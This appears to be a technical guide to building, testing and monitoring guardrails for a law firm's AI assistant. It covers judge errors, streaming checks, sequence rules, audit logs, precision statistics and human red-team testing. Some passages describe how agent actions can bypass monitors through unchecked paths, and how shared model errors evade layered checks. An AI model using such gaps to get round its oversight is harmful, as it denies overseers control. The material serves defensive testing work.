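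Using a second judge from another company hardly helped. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge came to between 1.26 and 1.43. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so better models may not fix this.

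A second model can repeat the first model's errors even if it is of a different type. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, but it saved money because the LLM judges cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

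Fixed rules are not enough on their own. Yang's default rules missed 52.9% of the cloud-computing and similar actions they didn't target. On another team's collection of risky scripts, the rules and judges failed on the same scripts more often than they would have if their failures were independent. None of these tests included attackers who adapted to the checks.

If the firm uses one model to write the answer, check whether the sources support it and verify its citations, a misreading of clause 12 may go undetected at all three steps. Agreement among the steps is weak evidence that the answer is correct because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a mistake that every model makes consistently leaves no contradiction to detect. The firm will gain more from a program that searches the amendment for "90 days" than from a third model-based check.

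Checks can also fail together because they read the same data. If someone enters the wrong matter number for a document, the permission check and a confidentiality rule based on that number will both treat the document as the wrong client's. In their survey of RAG protection, Liu and colleagues describe defences that remain vulnerable when 5 to 10% of document labels are wrong.

One benefit of shared errors is that they keep the total false-block rate down. If the five checks each have a 3% false-block rate and all stop the same good answers, the total stays at 3%. A firm that runs one model five times may see few false blocks and wrongly conclude that it has five good checks.

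### Delay and streaming

Checks that don't depend on one another's results can run at the same time. If the support check and the citation check each take two seconds, running them together takes two seconds rather than four. Revisions take longer, because each new draft has to go through the checks again.

Many assistants stream their answers, showing each word as the model generates it. A check that runs at the end is too late, because the user has already read the text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding back each sentence, or part of one, while a small model checks it and the assistant generates the next. The paper estimates the added delay for a 160-token answer split into 16 pieces.

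| Design | Added delay |
|---|---|
| One check after the whole answer | 36 ms |
| Pause for a check after each piece | 576 ms |
| Check each piece while generating the next | 36 ms |

The last figure rises to 102.5 ms when the assistant generates 320 tokens a second, because the check can no longer keep up. If the software doesn't hold text back, a slow check lets some unchecked text reach the user. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates that a check taking up to twice as long as generating one token lets roughly one extra token through.

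Unfinished answers are also harder to judge. SentGuard, which looks for harmful content, wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point during streaming. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59.4%.

Amazon's Bedrock service holds text back for checking by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. It applies the guardrail every 50 characters unless the deployer changes the interval (AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026)). A check can therefore fall in the middle of a sentence, when there may be enough text to spot an insult but not to check legal advice. For example, "The bakery can end the contract" might pass and appear on the screen before the model adds that the supplier first has a month to fix the problem.

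The firm should therefore hold the whole answer until the checks finish. At 80 tokens a second, a 160-token answer takes two seconds to generate, and the screen can show which check is running while the user waits.

### When a check crashes

If a check stops responding, the software can block everything that depends on it (failing closed) or let everything through (failing open). In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the guarantee the check provides. They would also treat a check that takes too long as a block.

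Relying on several checks makes the assistant less reliable. If five checks each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, at least one is down for about 0.5% of the time, or three and a half hours a month. The firm can reduce the disruption by deciding in advance what the assistant should stop doing when each check fails.

| Failed check | What the assistant can still do |
|---|---|
| Permission | Nothing that needs documents |
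| Confidentiality | Answer people inside the matter's team, but send nothing out |
| Support or citation | List the retrieved passages without a written answer |
| Legal authority | Answer, with every case marked "not checked" |

The firm's software should require an explicit "passed" from each check, since an empty list of problems may only mean that the check never ran. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports an experiment with four stacked defences in which wrapping the defences around one another cut off a ranking program's access to the stored data, so the program failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, but they warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

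### Permitted steps that form a forbidden sequence

An assistant may be allowed to read the note of the bakery owner's phone call and allowed to email the flour supplier. If it does both, the email could reveal the most she would pay to end the contract, and a confidentiality filter might miss the disclosure if the email paraphrases the note. A rule about sequences of actions can hold the email simply because the assistant read a privileged note earlier in the session.

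Kaptein and colleagues write each such rule as a function, π(A, P, s, Σ), which gives the probability that an agent's proposed action breaks the rule. A is the agent, P the steps it has taken so far, s the proposed action and Σ a record shared by all the organisation's agents. An ordinary permission check is a special case that ignores P and Σ.

The shared record, Σ, matters when two agents are involved. For example, a bank may separate its advisers, who know about unannounced deals, from its traders. If an advisory agent reads a deal file and then delegates a task to a trading agent, confidential information may cross that barrier even though each agent stayed within its own permissions. A rule that checks Σ can detect that the advisory agent has read restricted data and block the delegation.

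The software can keep a short summary of the history instead of rereading all of it before each step. The summary might include the most sensitive document read so far, whether a person has approved the action and which barriers apply.

To combine the rules, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that an action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ).

Ten rules that each score an action at 5% produce a combined score of 40%, which could block an action that no single rule would. The formula assumes the rules are independent, so several rules triggered by the same fact will exaggerate the risk. The scores also may not be probabilities. In the product the paper describes, from Kaptein's company Kyvvu, they only indicate severity.

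The paper reports no experiments, so the case for sequence rules depends on its examples. The examples are convincing, but the rules will also hold harmless emails, such as a question about an invoice that the assistant sends after reading the phone note. They can also miss violations. The software may not detect the actions of an agent that writes and runs its own code, and two agents working at the same moment may both consult a shared record that is out of date.

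### What the log should hold and who may read it

If the bakery's owner later complains about the advice, the firm will need to reconstruct how the assistant reached it. For each request, the log should record:

- the user, the time, the question and the documents retrieved or withheld, with their versions
- every draft, and each check's verdict and reason
- the version of each rule and the model that actually answered
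- any approval, the final text and its recipients

The log has to record the name of the model that handles each call. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 handled 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the logged name was the only sign of the change. The log also has to keep each LLM judge's original output, since an auditor who reruns the judge may get a different verdict.

A log this complete contains everything the checks protect, including the owner's $40,000 limit in a rejected draft and the title of the settlement that the junior lawyer may not see. Kaptein and colleagues suggest two levels of access. Auditors can routinely see which check ran and its result, while the text itself is kept under stricter control for use in investigating incidents. At a law firm, even the first level needs care, because the name of a new matter can reveal a takeover. Lawyers on the wrong side of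 an information barrier should see neither level, and the assistant should never be able to search the log.

The firm also has to decide how long to keep the text. If a client has a right to have personal data erased, an old draft in the log could still contain that data. Lupascu and Lupascu describe a system that records each deletion with as little data as possible, so the firm can show that it erased something without having to keep a copy of it.

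## Testing the checks before and after release

Before its lawyers start using the assistant, the firm can test it on questions for which it already knows the correct verdict. *RAG-TESTER* (2026), which describes a tool for testing document-based assistants, defines a test case as a set of documents, a question and an expected outcome. A test case for guardrails also needs to specify the user, because the correct verdict often depends on who is asking.

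| Check | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A visitor to the public website asks how termination clauses usually work | Answer |
| Permission | Two lawyers with different rights ask the same question | Each answer uses only documents that lawyer may open |
| Confidentiality | A restricted dummy document contains an invented fact | The fact never reaches anyone outside the test |
| Support and citation | A draft gives a 30-day notice period and cites the amendment | Send back for revision |
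| Legal authority | A draft cites a real decision that the free database lacks | "Not confirmed" |
| Approval | Someone edits an email after the partner approves it | Hold the email again |

Each scope question that the assistant must decline should be paired with a similar one that it must answer. A check that blocks every message containing "terminate" will correctly stop the assistant from advising the bakery's owner on her own contract, but it will also block the general question in the table. If the test left out that general question, the check would get a perfect score.

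### A table of users and documents

For the permission check, the firm can write down who should see what and test every cell.

| User | Bakery's amendment | Other client's settlement | Firm's template letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyer on the bakery's matter | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Lawyer who handled the settlement | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Lawyer who once represented the supplier | Block | Block | Allow |
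| Lawyer who left the bakery's matter this morning | Block | Block | Allow |

*ARBITER* (2025) used 389 test queries, each with a user's role and an expected result. A program can run such tests after every change. In an example from *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), a finance employee searches for salary data while the store holds a restricted personnel document. The test passes only if the document is missing from the results and the log contains a record of the denial.

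The "allow" cells matter as much as the "block" cells, because an assistant can pass a "block" test simply by failing to find the record. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants that remember their owner's life, found that assistants kept secrets mostly because they had failed to find them. In one system, the search left the relevant record out of its top ten results for 76.7% of the forbidden questions. The firm should therefore ask the same question about the settlement from both lawyers' accounts. If the lawyer who handled the settlement doesn't get the right answer, withholding it from the junior lawyer doesn't show that the guardrail works.

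A check can also block a forbidden request for the wrong reason. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) put each of 50 operations, such as a refund, in four situations, two with valid permission and two without. They ran the small model Qwen3.5-9B as a guardrail on 160 of these cases, using two output formats. All 80 forbidden operations were blocked with both formats, but 71 of the 80 permitted operations were completed with one format and only 10 with the other. With the second format, the model often produced verdicts that the software couldn't read, which stopped the operation. Unreadable verdicts accounted for 58 of that format's 80 blocks on forbidden operations. A test log should therefore record "denied" and "no usable verdict" separately.

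### Dummy documents and planted errors

A dummy document lets the firm test for leaks without risking a client's secrets. It might describe an invented settlement between the flour supplier and "Heron Foods" for $73,418, with access limited to a test account. The text should resemble real files so that the search would return it if the permission filter failed. The firm should check answers for the amount and the terms as well as the name, since the model may paraphrase. It can leave the document in place after release and set an alert for any of its details in an answer or an outgoing email.

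To test the support and citation checks, the firm can take correct answers and introduce the kinds of errors it worries about, such as an outdated notice period, a missing condition or "must" in place of "may". It should also include the original answers in the test, so that it can count how many correct answers the checks wrongly block.

Planted errors tend to be easier to find than real ones. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), models searched a software project's instructions for outdated statements, some planted and others naturally occurring.

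| Model | Planted errors found | Real errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65.0% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.0% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 41.1% |

This result comes from one project with 47 real errors, but the gap is large for all three models. Some planted errors were also hard to find. Only three of nine runs detected an outdated deadline, which is close to the mistake the firm most needs to catch in the bakery's contract. The firm should add real mistakes to its tests as lawyers report them, and treat a score on planted errors as an overestimate.

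### Approvals that must lapse

To test the approval check, a tester approves the email to the bakery's owner, changes "90 days" to "30 days" and tries to send it. The software should hold the email. The tester then repeats the test with a new recipient, a different attachment and an amendment added to the file after approval.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories about software products that had acted beyond what someone had approved. In five, the approval still applied after something changed, such as a script or a configuration entry. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the software did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded. The tester should therefore also compare what the partner saw on the screen with what the software sent.

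The time between approval and action also matters. *Approved Too Late* (2026) simulated five systems that adjust to changing conditions and found that between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts would have been different eight steps later. A contract file changes more slowly, but the wide range suggests that an approval's expiry time should depend on how fast the relevant facts change.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, tested a program that checks whether every route to an action passes through the right approval. They gave it 999 artificial workflows, some with no approval step, some with the wrong kind and some with approval on only some routes. It made no mistakes, which shows that its logic works on the faults they planted. The protection also requires that the assistant cannot bypass the approval. If the action is sending email, for example, the tester should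 try to send one with the assistant's own credentials and confirm that the mail server refuses.

Past review decisions are useful for testing a proposed exemption from approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 236,532 machine-translated passages that people had reviewed before publication. A rule exempting short, low-risk passages would have skipped another 8% of the reviews, but about 63% of the passages it skipped would have had a different outcome from the one the reviewer chose. The firm could run the same test on a year of partners' decisions before it exempts items such as routine scheduling emails.

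### Actions that never reach a check

All these tests assume that the action reaches the check. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how often that is true. They list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect. For example, the agent can call a tool through a gateway, start another program, open a network connection directly or schedule a task to run later. They then work out which paths a control can monitor under each of eight arrangements, ranging from no control to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

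Every arrangement except the one in the kernel misses the same five of the 15 paths, so combining the others doesn't catch them.

The same study also ran 15 test actions and compared each control's own records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. When the agent's built-in permission system and a gateway ran together, they checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and starting programs, took effect unchecked. The study also tested a commercial-style deployment with a kernel control, ActPlane, which checked only seven actions, none of them tool calls. ActPlane also can't identify which tool or conversation an operation belongs to.

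The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis. Guardscope also measures only whether a control checked an action, and a control can check an action and still wrongly allow it.

The law firm can apply the same method to email by comparing the mail server's list of sent messages with the assistant's log of verdicts. Any message without a verdict bypassed the checks. Toyoda and colleagues start each run with an action that the control must refuse, to confirm that the control is working, and the firm should do the same. It should then switch off each check in turn and confirm that the software fails closed. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) includes this step among its tests of a property-management database. It also raises the question of whether rules that hold on synthetic inputs hold on production data, since real files have missing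 labels and odd permissions that test writers don't anticipate.

### Why rare errors lower precision

Suppose the assistant's answers contain 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) are unsupported. A check with 80% recall flags 160 of these. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 supported claims, that adds 490 false flags. Of the 650 flags, 160 are correct, so precision is about 25%.

If p is the share of claims that are unsupported, r the recall and f the false-block rate, then

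precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The table keeps the same check and changes only how common the errors are.

| Unsupported claims among 10,000 | Real errors flagged | Good claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 50 | 40 | 498 | 7% |

If 2% of the items checked should be blocked, the false-block rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6% for half the flags to be correct. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 29%, so a firm that wants fewer wasted reviews should reduce false blocks first.

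In tests, precision falls when genuine cases are rare. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applied one detector to three datasets. Its precision averaged 95.5% on the two where most or all items were genuine cases, but was 18.3% on the third, where 10.5% of items were genuine. The formula had predicted 17.7%. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models find false entries in scientific reference lists. Claude Opus 4.7 found 90.6% of the false entries and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones. If 2% of entries were false, its precision would be 10.7%, and GPT-5.1's would be 4.0%.

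Precision also depends on which good items the test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculated one detector's precision when 2% of cases were attacks. It was 11.7% if the other cases were all plainly harmless and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A law firm's harmless questions often contain alarming words such as "fraud" and "breach", so a test that uses everyday chat as its good items will overstate the check's precision for that firm.

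### What a test with no leaks can show

Suppose 300 probes of the permission check produce no leaks. If the true leak rate were q, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 1%, so a leak rate of up to about 1% remains plausible at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of probes gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

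At 10,000 questions a day, a 1% leak rate would mean 100 leaks a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean probes, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one of the 300 probes causes a leak, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works for any number of leaks.

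A system that sometimes fails can also pass a test without a single failure. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a process with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 299 trials without a failure, enough to rule out a rate of 1%, about 22% of the time. Budigi and Sirigiri's single-query database design leaked on none of 1,000 queries, which the survey by Liu and colleagues describes as eliminating leakage "entirely". By the rule of three, a leak rate of up to 0.3% is still plausible, and Budigi and Sirigiri measured only 0.2% for the design it was meant to improve on, so the way the new design works is a better argument for it than the test result.

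The rule applies only if the probes are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question about one settlement are closer to a single probe. Arceo and Narsing ran their 300 probes only on synthetic documents, so the results are weaker evidence about a real firm's files. The result also depends on what counts as a leak, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out. A scoring program that looks only for copied sentences will report zero leaks no matter how often the model paraphrases confidential text.

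Repeating the same test of a fixed rule, such as the permission lookup, reveals nothing new until the data change. The firm should instead test different combinations, especially those involving nested groups, recent changes and documents with their own permissions.

### Choosing a blocking threshold from costs

Many statistical checks return a score, and the deployer decides how high it must be to block an answer. Let p be the probability that this answer has a problem, C_false the cost of blocking a good answer and C_miss the cost of letting a bad one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

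p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a needless block costs the firm $20 of a lawyer's time. If a mistake in an internal note costs $180 to fix, the check should block the note when the probability of a mistake is above 20/(20 + 180), or 10%. If a mistake in a letter ending a contract costs $20,000, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. A single threshold for every kind of answer would therefore be far too strict for the notes or far too lax for the letters.

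By this reasoning, a check with 25% precision can still be worth having. It produces about three false flags for each real error, so acting on every flag is worthwhile if a miss does more than about three times as much harm as a false block. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend a checker with few false alarms when reviewers' time is limited, and one with high recall when missing a fabrication is much worse than doing extra reviews.

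The formula needs a true probability, but a model's stated confidence may not be one. In HALLMARK, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy averaged about 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The firm can test its check's scores by collecting answers scored at about a 10% risk of being bad and counting how many were. The sample should come from ordinary work, because a score adjusted on a test set in which half the answers are bad will exaggerate the risk in an office where 2% are.

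### Auditing accepted items as well as flagged ones

Reviewing only the flagged claims measures the check's precision but not its recall, because the errors it missed are among the claims it accepted. In the example with 10,000 claims, the check accepts 9,350, of which 40 are unsupported. A random sample of 300 accepted claims would contain about one of them, too few to estimate recall reliably.

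A second judge can help reviewers choose which accepted claims to check. Suppose it disputes 350 of them. A lawyer reads 100 of those and finds 8 unsupported, then reads 300 of the other 9,000 and finds none. Scaling each result to the full size of its group gives an estimate of about 28 missed errors. Pooling the two samples would instead give 2% of all accepted claims, or 187, which is too high because the lawyer read a much larger share of the disputed claims. The estimate therefore has to weight each group by its actual size, as Masimov and colleagues did when they had a physician review accepted claims in their cardiology audit.

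With 28 misses, recall would be 160 out of 188, or 85%. But by the rule of three, there could be up to about 90 more misses among the 9,000, which would lower recall to 58%. Reporting both percentages shows the firm how uncertain an estimate based on 400 readings is.

### Measuring agreement between judges

An audit needs correct labels, but careful people disagree about them. The usual way to measure this disagreement is to have two people label the same items separately. The percentage of items they agree on is misleading when problems are rare. Suppose two lawyers each flag 20 of 1,000 claims, but only 5 of those claims are the same. They agree on 97% of the claims, mostly because both passed nearly everything.

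Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each flagged 2% at random would agree 96.08% of the time, so κ = (0.97 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. That is low enough to justify rewriting the firm's labelling rule before testing any software against these labels.

Jing and colleagues had three security experts label their 200 permission cases. All three agreed on 186, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.91. They settled the other 14 by discussion, though two still depended on how one read the rule about who may issue an approval. The firm should expect a few such cases and clarify the rule rather than overrule a reviewer.

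If an LLM judge scores the tests, the firm also has to check that judge against people's labels, because the choice of judge can determine the result. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), two Claude models labeled 648 outputs under six versions of a prompt, and one of the study's conclusions depended on the model and prompt. Rerunning the tests with a second judge and a reworded rubric is an easy way to check whether a difference between two guardrails is real. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, since models often share mistakes.

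### People who adapt to the check

A fixed list of questions doesn't show how well the assistant withstands someone who notices what it refuses and tries another approach. To test this, the firm can ask a few people who didn't build the checks to use ordinary accounts to pursue a goal, such as finding out the amount in the dummy settlement. They should know roughly how the checks work, as a curious employee soon would, and have time for long conversations. Few of the 118 papers in the survey of RAG protection test against this kind of attacker.

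The firm should count how many goals the testers reach, because a tester who fails 40 times and succeeds once has still obtained the secret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because it assumes independent attempts and each of these builds on the last. If nobody succeeds in two days, the firm has learned only that these testers could not do it in that time.

When someone gets past a check, the same person should try again after the repair, in case the fix blocks only the wording that worked. The successful conversation then becomes one of the regular tests.

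### Failures that other scores cannot offset

The firm will be tempted to combine its results into one score, but good citations don't make up for a leaked settlement. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, deal with this problem for assistants that advise the operators of chemical plants. Their framework puts each proposed action through five gates:

- whether the record of the action is complete
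- whether valid evidence supports it
- whether it addresses the hazard
- whether the assistant has the authority and followed procedure
- whether the physical consequences are acceptable

An action that passes all five gets a weighted score, in which authority and procedure count for 20%. ADMITBench gives no score to an action that exceeded the assistant's authority but was otherwise perfect, whereas an ordinary weighted average would give it 0.80. Holding, verifying and referring the matter to someone else count as valid actions, so an assistant isn't penalised for caution when the evidence is poor.

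ADMITBench gives no score to an action that fails a gate, because a zero would still place the action in the ranking. If a deployer reports only the average score, leaving out these failures makes the result look better. The number of failures therefore has to come first, and Misra and colleagues recommend reporting it for each gate, along with the first failure and all the others. The rule is sensible, but ADMITBench so far covers only a reactor and a distillation column and reports no results for any model, so it provides no evidence of what the rule achieves.

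For the law firm, the hard failures might be showing a document to someone who isn't allowed to see it, sending advice without approval and presenting an invented case as confirmed. If testing turns up even one of these, the firm should hold the release until it has found the cause. For unsupported claims, the firm can instead set a target for recall, the share of such claims the check catches, because no check will catch them all.

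### Retesting after a change

The firm needs to repeat its tests whenever it changes a model, a prompt, a rule or the way it indexes documents. A new version of a model can judge the same material very differently from the last. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), successive versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same research papers. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 82% of them on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, from September, rated only 12% there. Rerunning either version switched only one paper between accept and reject, so random variation doesn't explain the drop. A threshold set for the older version would therefore not work with the newer one.

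A model's behaviour can change even when the firm keeps using the same model. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false-flag rate in HALLMARK rose from 7.2% to 15.4% with the same model name and settings. That increase would add about 800 false flags on 9,800 good claims. Kim and colleagues used the model through another company's service, which may be the cause, but many deployers do the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found changes in the behaviour of a Claude model that Anthropic documents as fixed. It recommends recording the date of each run and repeating a set of reference questions. The firm could run 200 such questions every night.

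Comparing totals before and after a change can hide new faults. In one comparison, Jing and colleagues changed the output format of their Qwen3.5-9B guardrail. It then correctly allowed 13 requests that it had previously blocked, but wrongly blocked two that it had previously allowed, a refund and a handover between clinicians. In another test, a second guardrail blocked the only request that the first had wrongly approved, but it also blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed.

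One proposal is to accept a change only if the new version blocks every forbidden action on one list, returns a usable verdict every time and still allows every request on a second list. The deployer writes both lists beforehand, and improvements elsewhere can't make up for a new failure. A law firm's second list might include a junior lawyer's question about a bakery's notice period.

### Monitoring the assistant in use

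Before a new check starts blocking answers, the firm can run it for a few weeks and only record which answers it would have blocked. This lets the firm measure the false-block rate on real questions without affecting users.

After that, the simplest thing to watch is how often each check returns each verdict. If the support check normally flags 650 of 10,000 claims a day, chance alone should move the count by up to about 25 in either direction on most days. A day with 750 flags needs an explanation, such as a new model or a batch of badly scanned contracts. A day with no flags is more urgent, because the check has probably stopped running.

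Those counts can't reveal a mistake that the check has always missed, but the partner's random sample of unreviewed answers can. Every user also needs an easy way to report a wrong answer or a needless refusal. When a report is correct, someone should search the log for other answers with the same fault, tell the people who received them and add the case to the tests. The firm should hide some test cases from the people who adjust the checks, who will otherwise tune the checks to the questions they know.
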